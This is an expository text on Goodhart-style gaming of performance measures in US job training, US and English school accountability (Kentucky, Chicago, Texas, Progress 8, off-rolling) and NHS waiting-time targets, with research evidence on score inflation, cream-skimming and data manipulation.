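Between 1987 and 1989, the 16 centres randomly assigned the applicants they had accepted either to a group that could enter the programme or to one that could not for 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings estimates the programme's effect on earnings, and no centre received an award based on it.

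Heckman and colleagues estimated that, over 18 months, the programme raised earnings by about $925 for women on welfare and $712 for other women. The estimated gain for men not on welfare was about $723, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain. The long-run effect for young men was negative.

They then asked whether the government's measures could identify the people who gained most. An experiment cannot reveal any one person's gain, because nobody both takes part and stays out. So they formed 43 overlapping groups of each sex, using characteristics such as age, schooling, race and welfare receipt. For each group $j$ they estimated the gain $\Delta_j$ and the average score $Y_j$ on a performance measure, and fitted the line

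$$\Delta_j = \alpha + \beta Y_j + \text{error}.$$

If a measure is a good guide to gains, $\beta$ should be clearly positive. Heckman and colleagues compared four measures, two taken when trainees left and two taken 13 weeks later, with gains in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. This gave 16 estimates for each sex, and 15 of the 16 for women were negative. For each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving, the 18-month earnings gain was $578 smaller.

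These figures are too weak to show that the measures were negatively related to gains. Only one of the 32 estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. It is safer to conclude that the measures were of almost no use for identifying who benefited, since none explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains between groups.

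The measures taken after 13 weeks usually did no better than the earlier ones, and often did worse. The one promising exception was among men, where each extra ten percentage points in the share working at 13 weeks went with about $1,870 more in earnings gains over 30 months, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The same measure was not useful among women. Waiting three months to measure employment still does not show whether the trainee would have had a job without the training. Good training can also lower earnings at first if it encourages someone to go on to further study.

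Barnow and Smith pointed out that this kind of test can miss some of the good the awards do. If the awards made all staff work harder and so raised every trainee's gain by $10, $\alpha$ would rise by $10 and $\beta$ would not change. Even so, other studies give little reason to trust the scores. Of the seven studies that Barnow and Smith reviewed, including this one, only one clearly favoured such measures, and it covered a single course for home health aides. Another examined the Job Corps, a separate programme for young people. Centres that ranked in the top third for three years running did not produce systematically larger gains than those that stayed in the bottom third.

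### Did centres pick easier clients?

A centre could also raise its score by admitting people who would soon find work anyway, a practice known as *cream-skimming*. In Tennessee in 1987, about 71% of trainees found jobs. One study estimated that the figure would have been 62% if the centres had served a random selection of eligible people. But much of that gap may be due to who applied. People with fewer than ten years of schooling, for example, had often never heard of the programme.

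Evidence from later in the admissions process is more informative, because staff had more influence at that stage. Among accepted applicants, those who were Black, had not finished high school or came from poorer families were less likely to enrol, though some may have chosen not to. In Corpus Christi, Texas, by contrast, caseworkers favoured applicants with poor earnings prospects, even though this lowered the centre's score. Heckman and colleagues attributed this to the staff's wish to help the neediest.

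Cream-skimming, or choosing stronger applicants over weaker ones, was often unfair but probably cost the programme little in total earnings. If we assume that training did not change how people ranked by earnings, women gained roughly the same amount from the 20th to the 90th percentile of earnings, and nothing below the 20th.

Some states gave centres extra credit for enrolling particular groups. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that caseworkers enrolled more people from the favoured groups, and that the additional recruits performed worse than those already coming in. The incentive reduced cream-skimming between groups, but staff could still choose the strongest applicants within each group.

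### Wage records and a smaller client list

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which took effect in 2000, required states to check whether people were working by using the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which a training centre cannot edit. Previously, centre staff had phoned people to ask. The new system also followed people for six months, surveyed trainees and employers about their satisfaction, and compared earnings before and after the programme.

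Comparing earnings before and after training seemed closer to the goal, but it could overstate the benefit because people often seek training just after their earnings have fallen. If someone who normally earns $10,000 in six months loses a job, earns $4,000 in the six months before training and then returns to $10,000, the measure shows a $6,000 gain even if the training was useless. The government later dropped the measure.

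At the same time, the Department of Labor stopped using a statistical model to adjust targets for local conditions and client mix, and negotiated targets with each state instead. A working group of practitioners had advised keeping the model, but officials wanted to signal a break with the old programme, and states had complained about the burden of collecting the data. Negotiation also brought back something like the Soviet ratchet. Heckman and colleagues warned that pressure to show continuous improvement gave agencies a reason to perform modestly at first so that they could improve later.

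Centres now had more reason to avoid difficult clients and an easy way to do it. They could no longer choose the date or alter the wage record, but they could still decide whose record would count, because only people who received substantial help from staff had to be registered. Anyone else could use basic services such as job listings without being counted. The Department of Labor's Chicago office surveyed states and found that registrations were about half of enrolment under the old programme. Its report acknowledged that start-up problems might explain part of the drop, but it also found that local areas were registering people according to their chance of success, and it singled out the earnings-gain measure as a concern. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed all 50 states. Many replied that the need to meet performance levels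 might be the driving factor in who got services.

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act replaced the 1998 law in 2014. It kept the wage records, measured employment in the second and fourth quarters after people left, and required a statistical model to adjust state targets for economic conditions and client mix. The adjustment reduces the penalty for serving people whose disadvantages appear in the data. Medicare similarly adjusts payments for how sick patients are. But a caseworker who interviews two applicants with identical records may still be able to tell which will find a job first.

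## School test scores in the United States and England

Researchers had one experiment for checking the job-training centres' scores, but they can check American schools' scores against a permanent federal programme, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of pupils since 1969. The government now publishes NAEP results for states and some large cities but not for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for the test. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, described NAEP's stakes as low but not absent, since officials publish the state results partly to encourage improvement.

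When scores on a test with rewards attached rise by more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, researchers call the difference *score inflation*. A test can cover only a small part of a subject. If teachers concentrate on what is likely to come up, scores rise but no longer show how well pupils know the rest of the subject, even if nobody cheats.

### Kentucky's richer test

In the early 1990s Kentucky tried to prevent score inflation by changing its test. Multiple-choice tests had encouraged narrow drilling, so the new test, KIRIS, relied partly on longer tasks in which pupils had to demonstrate their skills. The state rewarded or penalised schools based largely on changes in their KIRIS scores, and the scores rose fast.

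Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined those gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Fourth-graders, who are nine or ten, made large gains in reading on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but no matching gain on NAEP. In mathematics, Kentucky's NAEP gains were about a quarter as large as its KIRIS gains. Those NAEP gains were also typical of other states, so they may have had nothing to do with KIRIS. High-school pupils' KIRIS gains in reading and mathematics did not show up on the ACT, a college-admissions test, and their science gains were five times larger on KIRIS than on the ACT.

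Differences in what the two tests cover could explain some of the gap, although Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly around NAEP's framework. Koretz and Barron also found that schools with large gains tended to do unusually well on questions reused from earlier years compared with new ones, which suggests that teachers had coached pupils on old papers. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers likewise gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than improved knowledge.

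Koretz later argued in Education Week (2008) that matching a test closely to the curriculum does not prevent inflation, because teachers can still neglect important material that the test leaves out. They can do this only if they can predict the test, which close matching can make easier. Kentucky's longer tasks also made scores less accurate, and by 1998 the legislature had replaced KIRIS with a test that relied less on them. John Poggio, one of the state's technical advisers, said that directly comparing the two tests was "fraught with problems" (Education Week, 2001). Changing the test may have reduced coaching, but it also made any reduction harder to detect.

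### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cases in which teachers or administrators changed pupils' answers. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on Chicago's main standardised test between 1993 and 2000.

Cheating tends to leave two traces. A class's scores jump one year and then barely rise or even fall the next, because the pupils never learned the material. The answers also show odd patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Honest classes sometimes show one of these traces by chance, but seldom both.

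Suppose that 4% of honest classes have suspicious scores and 4% have suspicious answers, and that the two are unrelated. Among 1,000 honest classes, chance alone would produce 1.6 with both. If 15 classes have both, then about 13 of them probably involved cheating. In general, the estimate is

$$N_{\text{both}} - N \times S \times A,$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $N_{\text{both}}$ the number with both traces, and $S$ and $A$ the shares of honest classes with suspicious scores and suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated $S$ and $A$ from classes that were unlikely to include many cheats.

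They concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure was probably higher. When they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method caught a little over half of the crude cases and about a third of the careful ones. It also could not detect teachers who gave pupils extra time.

Chicago's school system then tested the method by retesting 117 classrooms under close supervision in 2002, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003). Scores in the classes the method had flagged fell by more than a school year's progress. Classes with large gains but normal answers did slightly better in reading than the first time. This is strong evidence that the method could tell cheating from good teaching.

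Cheating also increased when the stakes rose, as Campbell's law predicts. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading, and began holding back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating increased sharply in low-scoring classrooms but not in average or high-scoring ones. But it was too rare to explain the city's rising results. If the new rules led to cheating in an extra 0.5% of classrooms, and each case raised scores by two school years, the city's average would rise by only 0.01 of a year. Jacob and Levitt thought schools could prevent much of the cheating cheaply by having outsiders supervise the tests.

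### Pupils near the pass mark

Supervision does not stop honest teachers from choosing which pupils to help. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required states to test pupils every year and judge schools by the share who were "proficient", with a target of 100% by 2014. A school gained nothing by helping a pupil who would pass or fail regardless.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010, *Left Behind by Design*) studied how Chicago pupils' scores changed after the 1996 reforms and again after No Child Left Behind. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the least academically advantaged. The pattern varied with the difficulty of the proficiency standard, as expected if schools were responding to the pass mark. They also quoted a press account in which someone recalled being told to "cross off the kids who would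 never pass", then cross off those who would pass anyway, and work with the rest.

Even cheating followed this pattern. Before 1996, Chicago teachers who cheated were more likely to alter the answers of higher-achieving pupils. Jacob and Levitt found that they then shifted towards lower-achieving pupils, whose results now decided whether the school went on probation.

### Did American pupils learn more?

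High stakes still seem to have produced some real learning. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) compared NAEP scores in states where the law introduced penalties for schools with scores in states that already had similar penalties. It found that mathematics scores rose for younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones, but found no such improvement in reading. By 2007 the mathematics gain for fourth-graders was a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a national policy. Because schools had almost no reason to coach pupils for NAEP, this gain is good evidence that pupils knew more mathematics.

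The evidence from Texas is more mixed. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* raised serious questions about whether the state's large gains in the 1990s were real. A 2016 study by the economist David Deming and colleagues followed pupils from the same period into adulthood. The pass rate that Texas required rose each year, so a high school could be safe with one year group and at risk of a "Low-Performing" rating with the next. Pupils in the year groups at risk did better on the state test. They were also more likely to finish a four-year college degree and earned about 1% more at age 25.

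But some schools were trying to reach the higher "Recognized" rating instead. They classified more low-scoring pupils as needing special education, which could keep their scores out of the rating. Those low-scoring pupils later completed less education and earned less. The same test pressure therefore helped some pupils and harmed others, depending on whether the school found it easier to teach them or to exclude their scores. A study of score inflation alone would have missed both effects.

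American officials later moved away from counting only who passed. In 2009–10, for example, Delaware gave schools 150 points for a pupil who rose from the lowest level to the next, still below proficiency, and 300 for one who reached proficiency. Ho and Polikoff reported that by 2018, 47 states and Washington, DC, used some measure of pupils' growth. But the law that replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 greatly reduced the number of schools under real pressure, so any fall in gaming since then could be due to either the better measure or the reduced pressure.

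State scores still rise faster than NAEP scores. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared the two from 2009 to 2024 and estimated that the gap widened by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. At that rate, a state's results would overstate progress by a quarter of a standard deviation after a decade on the same test. Coaching could explain some of the gap, but so could differences in what the tests cover or which pupils take them.

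### England's five good grades

England began publishing national tables of school results in 1992. For most of the next two decades, the headline figure was the share of pupils with at least five grades of A* to C in GCSEs, the exams that most pupils take at 16. The goal was for schools to educate all their pupils well, but a school could raise its figure by moving a pupil from a D to a C in a fifth subject and not by moving one from a G to an E or from a B to an A*. In 2005 Simon Burgess, Carol Propper and colleagues concluded that this incentive had reduced the progress of the lowest-attaining pupils.

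Schools could also change what pupils studied. The tables counted vocational courses as equivalent to GCSEs, some of them as four GCSEs each. A pupil who passed one of those needed only one more good grade to reach five. The government closed part of this loophole in 2006 by requiring English and mathematics to be among the five, but a single course could still supply the other three.

In 2011 Alison Wolf, who had reviewed vocational education for the government, reported that the tables were pushing schools towards qualifications that did little for pupils' prospects. The number of equivalent qualifications that pupils took by age 16 had risen from about 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010. Some of these courses were useful, so the growth was not all gaming, but employers and colleges valued many of them less than four GCSEs. From 2014 the government cut the list of equivalents from more than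 3,000 to 125 and counted each as one GCSE at most.

There is some evidence that this change was for the better. In a 2016 report for the Sutton Trust, an education charity, Rebecca Allen and Dave Thomson examined 300 schools that had moved sharply towards academic subjects from 2010. Pupils at these schools were slightly more likely than similar pupils elsewhere to get good grades in English and mathematics. They were also slightly less likely to drop out of education after 16, although the tables did not reward schools for keeping them in education. But these schools had chosen to change, and they may have been improving in other ways.

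### How Progress 8 works

In 2016 the government replaced the five-grade measure with Progress 8, which compares each pupil's results with those of pupils across England who had similar test scores at the end of primary school. English and mathematics normally count double. Three more results must come from a list of academic subjects, and the last three can come from any approved GCSE or equivalent. GCSE grades now run from 9 down to 1, with 4 roughly equal to the old C.

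Take an invented pupil with these results:

| Part of the measure | Results that count | Points |
|---|---|---|
| English, doubled | Language 5 | 10 |
| Mathematics, doubled | 4 | 8 |
| Three academic subjects | Combined science 4 and 4, geography 5 | 13 |
| Three other subjects | English literature 4, art 6, computing certificate 7 | 17 |
| Total | | 48 |

Progress 8 compares each pupil's exam points with the average for pupils who had similar primary-school scores. If that average is 45, a pupil with 48 points is 3 points ahead. Dividing the 3 points by ten gives a Progress 8 score of +0.3. The divisor is ten because the measure covers eight subjects and counts English and mathematics twice. A school's score is the average over all its pupils.

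If the pupil's art grade rose from 6 to 8, Progress 8 would rise by 0.2, but the old measure would not change. If the mathematics grade fell from 4 to 3, the pupil would fail the old measure but lose only 0.2 on Progress 8. Schools therefore have reason to help every pupil in every subject that counts. They still have some reason to focus on the borderline, because the tables continue to show how many pupils get a good pass in both English and mathematics.

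Progress 8 is also fairer to schools whose pupils arrive with low scores, but it doesn't adjust for poverty or other family circumstances, which affect progress during secondary school as well as before it. George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein showed in 2019 that adjusting for pupils' backgrounds would substantially change many schools' rankings. A school can still improve its score by attracting pupils likely to make faster progress, much as a job-training centre could choose between applicants with identical records.

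The national average Progress 8 score is always close to zero because expected scores are calculated from the results of pupils in the same year. Progress 8 can therefore be used to compare schools, but it cannot show whether schools as a whole have improved.

### The computing certificate

The worked example shows a weakness in the last three slots. The pupil's computing certificate earns 7 points. If the pupil had taken history instead and got a 4, the total would be 45 and the Progress 8 score would be zero, so the certificate accounts for all of the pupil's apparent extra progress.

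Many schools used one such certificate, the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), which tests the use of word processors, spreadsheets and similar software. Some taught it in a few days, and pupils typically got much better grades in it than in their GCSEs. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016, several times as many as the year before. That autumn, the government announced that the certificate would not count from 2018, and entries collapsed.

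The rise and collapse in entries are strong evidence that schools had entered pupils mainly for the points, since basic computing skills did not suddenly become less useful in 2018. The gaming had shifted from the old equivalents to a new one, but on a smaller scale, because the new rules let each certificate fill only one slot. Officials could also end it quickly because they could see the entries in national data.

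### Pupils who left before the exams

A school can also raise its Progress 8 score by losing a pupil. Suppose a pupil expected to score 45 takes no exams. Under the original rules, that pupil's Progress 8 score was −4.5. In a year group of 150, one such pupil lowered the school's average by 0.03, and ten lowered it by 0.3. A school's results include only pupils on its roll in January of the exam year, so a school could avoid the loss if the pupil left before then. From 2018 the government limited how far one very low score could pull down the average, which weakened the incentive without removing it.

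Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, defines *off-rolling* as removing a pupil without a formal exclusion when this mainly serves the school's interests. It found that about 19,000 pupils, or 4% of the year group, left their school between January 2016 and January 2017, the last January before their exams. About half did not reappear in another state school. Pupils with special educational needs or from poor families were much more likely to leave.

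The data show that these pupils left, but not why. Some families moved abroad, chose private schools or decided to teach their children at home. About a quarter of teachers in a 2019 survey for Ofsted said they had seen off-rolling, which makes the practice hard to dismiss, but teachers may disagree about which departures count. Off-rolling also began before Progress 8. The old measure gave schools a reason to lose pupils who were likely to fail, so Progress 8 cannot account for all off-rolling.

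Education Datalab, a research group, also proposed a better measure for this, which would count each pupil towards the results of every secondary school they had attended, in proportion to the time spent there. A school that removed a pupil just before the exams would still carry most of the responsibility for the pupil's results. The government has not adopted the idea in its headline tables.

### Wales without league tables

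Pupils in Wales sat the same kind of exams as pupils in England, and Welsh schools appeared in similar tables until 2001, when the Welsh government stopped publishing them. In a study published in 2013, Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth used the change as a natural experiment, comparing how much progress similar pupils made in the two countries before and after it.

Welsh pupils fell behind by the equivalent of about two GCSE grades each, in total across all their subjects. The loss was concentrated outside the best-performing quarter of schools, which showed no effect. One plausible reason is that the top schools had other reasons to do well, while weaker schools had felt most of the pressure from league tables.

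The comparison relied on exam results, which the English tables rewarded. English schools were finding easier ways to collect grades in those same years, so part of the gap could reflect gaming in England rather than lost learning in Wales. In PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that carries no rewards for schools, Wales scored 11 points below England in mathematics in 2006 and 26 points below in 2022. This suggests that the lost learning in Wales was real. But Wales first took part separately in 2006, so there is no Welsh score from before Wales ended its tables, and the two countries' curriculums and spending also differed.

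After poor PISA results, Wales introduced rating bands for secondary schools in 2011. It then replaced them with a colour-coded system, which it suspended during the pandemic and later abolished. Because Wales had school ratings for part of this period, the later PISA gap cannot show the effect of twenty years without them. On balance, the Welsh evidence gives little support to the idea that England would have done better by publishing nothing, but it leaves open whether England would have done better with tables that were harder to game.

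### Progress 8 and inspection since 2025

England has no Progress 8 scores for 2025 or 2026 because the measure needs pupils' primary-school test results as a baseline. Pupils who took GCSEs in those years would have sat the primary tests in 2020 and 2021, but the government cancelled them because of the pandemic. The Department for Education plans to bring the measure back for the 2027 exams.

Progress 8 may return in a different form. In November 2025 a government curriculum review led by Becky Francis recommended keeping it but dropping the English Baccalaureate, which measures how many pupils take a set group of academic subjects. The government agreed to drop the Baccalaureate and also proposed changing Progress 8 to reserve two slots for science and give schools more reason to offer a mix of humanities, languages and creative subjects. Arts teachers had long complained that the existing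 slots left too little room for their subjects.

Inspection has changed too. In September 2024 Ofsted stopped giving state schools a single overall grade, after a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to the suicide of a headteacher, Ruth Perry. In November 2025 it introduced report cards that grade several areas separately on a five-point scale. One area is inclusion, which covers how well a school serves disadvantaged pupils and those with special needs, so a school that pushes such pupils out now risks a poor grade. But inspectors visit only every few years, while the exam tables come out annually. Until Progress 8 returns, those tables compare the latest results without adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, which favours schools that admit high-scoring children.

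## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals and ambulances

England's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, and for decades many of them waited a year or more for an operation. In 2000 the government promised to end the longest waits. From 2001 it gave each local NHS organisation, known as a trust, a published rating of zero to three stars, much as it already published league tables for schools. The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, but a few key targets mattered most:

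- Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. From December 2004 the required share was 98%.
- Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. This target dated from 1996, but it became a key target only in 2002–03.
- No patient was to wait more than 18 months for a planned operation by March 2001. The limit then fell in steps to six months by December 2005.

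The goal was prompt and safe treatment, and the proxy was the share of patients whose wait fell within each time limit. Chief executives of trusts rated zero stars risked losing their jobs, while three-star trusts gained more freedom from central control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning.

The recorded results improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients stayed longer than four hours, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached just 40% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but three years later the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

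### How trusts stopped the clock

The number of ambulance calls normally falls gradually as response times get longer. In some trusts, inspectors instead found a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. They found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. Crews hurrying to meet the limit could also cause some bunching, but they are unlikely to have timed their arrivals so precisely.

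Trusts could also raise the figure without altering recorded times. They started the clock at different points and classified different shares of emergency calls as life-threatening, from fewer than 10% in some trusts to more than half in others. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. That would be diversion, because ambulances would actually arrive sooner in towns while rural patients waited longer.

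Some emergency departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target limited the time that patients who needed a ward bed could spend on a trolley to 12 hours, and some hospitals responded by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors also reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance.

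Patient surveys provided a rough independent check. Official figures for 2004–05 recorded 96% of emergency patients as leaving within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. People may misremember how long they waited, so the gap does not measure cheating exactly. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood described came from diversion. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

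Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the recorded improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. The government had promised shorter waits, so it had little incentive to check the data more thoroughly.

### The comparison with Scotland

Scotland is a good comparison for planned operations because it shared England's health policies until 1999, when a new Scottish government took control of its health service. Scotland kept some waiting-time goals, but it did not publish each hospital's results or threaten managers who missed them. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in the two countries between 1997 and 2004.

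Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait exceeded by only one patient in ten fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment and added more people to their waiting lists, so they had not shortened waits by turning people away. There was no sign that they discharged patients sooner or admitted fewer emergencies. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison with Wales, and an earlier version also found that the English targets reduced waits.

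Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, and deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points more. The targets probably didn't cause the second difference, because people having heart attacks do not join a waiting list. Within England, the hospitals under most pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates than the rest. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the targets did not increase deaths than that they reduced them.

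Propper and colleagues did find some manipulation of the lists. They measured pressure on a hospital as the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit that quarter unless it treated them. Each extra percentage point raised admissions by just under 1%, but it also raised suspensions, which stopped the count of a patient's waiting time, by 1.9% and removals from the list by 2.7%. Some of this may have been legitimate upkeep of the lists. The death rates covered only treated patients, so they could not show what happened to people who came off the list without treatment.

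OHE, a health economics institute, summarised a later study of 161 trusts in *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Shorter waits went with more patients returning to hospital within 28 days, but also with larger patient-reported health gains. Hospitals might have shortened waits by becoming more efficient or by sending people home too early, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

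### Did the four-hour target save lives?

The four-hour target applied to every English emergency department at once, and there were no systematic records of waits from before it began. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, therefore studied the bunching of waits around the four-hour mark, using records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, 95% of visits had to finish within four hours. A hospital that missed that share in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

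Their method has three steps:

1. Count how many patients leave in each ten-minute interval after arrival. There is a large spike just before four hours. Fit a smooth curve to the intervals well away from the limit, and use it to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target. The extra patients before four hours should match the missing patients after it. These are the people whom the target moved forward.
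2. Fit a similar curve to the death rate at each leaving time. This estimates how many deaths to expect, without the target, among patients who leave shortly before four hours and among those who leave later.
3. Combine the two death rates in the proportions found in step 1, and compare the result with the actual death rate among patients who left between three and four hours.

The third step is necessary because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that 70% of the people leaving in the fourth hour would have left then anyway and that the target moved the other 30% forward. Without the target, 2.5% of the first group and 3.5% of the second would have died within 30 days. The expected death rate for the mixture is

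$$0.7 \times 2.5 + 0.3 \times 3.5 = 2.8\%.$$

If 2.4% actually died, the target's estimated effect is a fall in mortality of 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Someone who did not account for the moved patients would expect 2.5% to die and would estimate a fall of only 0.1 percentage points.

The percentages in this example are invented, but the effect matches the real estimate. Gruber and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among patients leaving in the hour before the limit. Deaths within a year fell by about 3%. The target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients near the limit, and by 59 minutes for those who left within four hours only because of the target.

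The target also distorted treatment. A patient's measured wait ended on admission to a ward, and the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. The extra admissions involved little additional treatment, so many seem to have been made to meet the deadline. They still raised the cost of inpatient care by about 5%. Even so, if the benefit lasted only a year, the government paid about $43,000 for each year of life saved, roughly the most British officials would normally pay.

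Faster care seems more likely than the extra admissions to explain the fall in deaths. Across 36 diagnosis groups, deaths fell most where waits fell most, but there was no such pattern for admissions. Gruber and colleagues acknowledged in VoxEU that these comparisons did not establish cause and effect.

The main doubt about the method is whether the patients who were moved forward resembled those who still stayed past four hours. Gruber and colleagues compared the two groups on characteristics that emergency staff cannot change. The groups matched on age and on arrival by ambulance, but the patients moved forward were slightly more likely to be women and had a somewhat worse history of illness. Moving sicker patients forward would make the estimated benefit too small. But staff know things about patients that are not in the records. If they moved patients who looked stable through faster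 and kept the worrying ones longer, some of the apparent benefit would come from that choice.

The method also assumes that the target made no difference to patients who stayed well past the limit. If staff paid less attention to patients who had already passed it, more of those patients would die. The expected death rate in step 2 would then be too high, and the target would look better than it was. Falsified times, however, are unlikely to explain the result, because the pattern of final digits suggested that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records, far less than the ambulance inspections might suggest.

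The estimate covers only the effect of the deadline in departments that had already reorganised around it. It leaves out any benefit from the staff and computer systems that hospitals added to meet the target, and any harm from spending money on them.

Other research also suggests that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than five million English patients between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. Evidence that a target prevents such deaths is harder to find. Open Forum reports that Australia introduced a four-hour rule from 2009, and that researchers there found less crowding but could not establish whether fewer patients died. The English target probably saved lives, but the 14% figure is less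 certain than its precision suggests.

### A new clock for ambulances

By the mid-2010s, ambulance services had found other ways to meet the eight-minute target. A paramedic arriving by motorbike or car could stop the clock, even if the patient then waited much longer for a vehicle that could take them to hospital. Controllers also sent several vehicles to one call and cancelled all but the first to arrive.

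In 2017 NHS England, which runs the health service, replaced the old target. Call handlers got more time to find out what was wrong before the clock started, except in the most obvious emergencies. Calls now fall into four categories. For the most urgent, such as a cardiac arrest, the average response time should be seven minutes, and nine in ten patients should get help within 15. For the second category, which includes most strokes and heart attacks, the targets are 18 and 40 minutes. If a patient in this category needs to go to hospital, the clock stops only when the vehicle that takes them arrives.

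Under the old eight-minute target, controllers had little reason to hurry to a call already past the limit, much as schools had little reason to help pupils far below the pass mark. The target is now an average, so every extra minute counts. The separate limit for nine in ten patients discourages services from neglecting remote places to improve the average, but it doesn't cap the wait for the remaining tenth.

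Researchers at the University of Sheffield evaluated the trials, which covered more than 14 million calls. They found that services used their vehicles more efficiently and found no sign that the change had made patients less safe. The evaluation had much better data on response times than on survival, so it supports using the new measure to run an ambulance service but does not show that the measure saved lives.

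Performance collapsed despite the new measure. In December 2022 the average response to a second-category call took more than 90 minutes, five times the target. One major cause was that ambulances were queuing outside full hospitals, as they had in the early 2000s, which left too few free to answer calls. Under the old rule, sending a paramedic in a car could have hidden many of these waits.

### Counting twelve hours from arrival

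The old 12-hour measure had a similar weakness. England counted these waits from the moment doctors decided to admit a patient. Someone who arrived at 8 a.m., got a decision at 4 p.m. and reached a ward at 2 a.m. had spent 18 hours in the department, but the statistics recorded a ten-hour wait. A hospital could improve its figure by delaying the decision.

In 2023 NHS England began publishing monthly figures that counted from arrival. In 2024 about 1.7 million patients spent at least 12 hours in major emergency departments, while the old measure recorded roughly half a million 12-hour waits. The two figures cover slightly different groups, since the new one also includes patients who eventually go home. But under the new measure, staff can't shorten the recorded wait by delaying the decision to admit, and more of the time patients spend waiting is counted.

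NHS England considered dropping the four-hour target, which hospitals had not met nationally since 2015. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) argued for keeping it, citing the finding of one extra death per 82 delayed patients. The government kept the target but set easier interim goals. The goal for March 2024 was 76% of patients within four hours, and the hospitals with the best results were offered extra money for buildings and equipment. Emergency doctors objected that the easiest way to win this money was to speed up care for patients with minor problems, who count the same towards the target as sicker patients.

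### League tables and removals from waiting lists

Star ratings ended in 2005, but NHS England began publicly ranking trusts again in September 2025 and updates the rankings every quarter. The league tables combine measures such as waiting times, ambulance responses and finances. The best trusts get more freedom, and managers of those that keep doing badly may lose pay. Specialist hospitals took most of the top places in the first ranking. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which came first, faces very different demands from a general hospital. The tables are too new to show whether patients benefit, but they increase the rewards and penalties tied to waiting lists.

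The government also wanted 65% of people on the list for planned care to have waited less than 18 weeks by March 2026. A hospital can reach such a target by treating people or by removing them from the list. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 people on a list, or 62%, have waited less than 18 weeks. If the hospital removes 50 of the 380 who have waited longer, without treating them, the figure rises to 620 out of 950, or 65.3%, which meets the target.

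Some removals are proper, and NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) gives examples such as duplicate entries and referrals to a hospital that does not perform the procedure. Hospitals find many of these through *validation*, or checking whether people on the list still need to be there. Removals that do not appear in the figures as completed care are called *unreported removals*. An official answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS: Waiting Lists* put them at 2.07 million between April and November 2025, or 14.3% of everyone who left the list. Some of these patients may have had treatment that the hospital recorded late, but Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* concluded that public data did not show how many.

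Hospitals have had a financial incentive to validate their waiting lists. LBC reported that they received £33 for each patient removed through validation, and Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* put the total at around £3 million a month. That would pay for about 90,000 removals a month, roughly a third of the monthly average of unreported removals in 2025.

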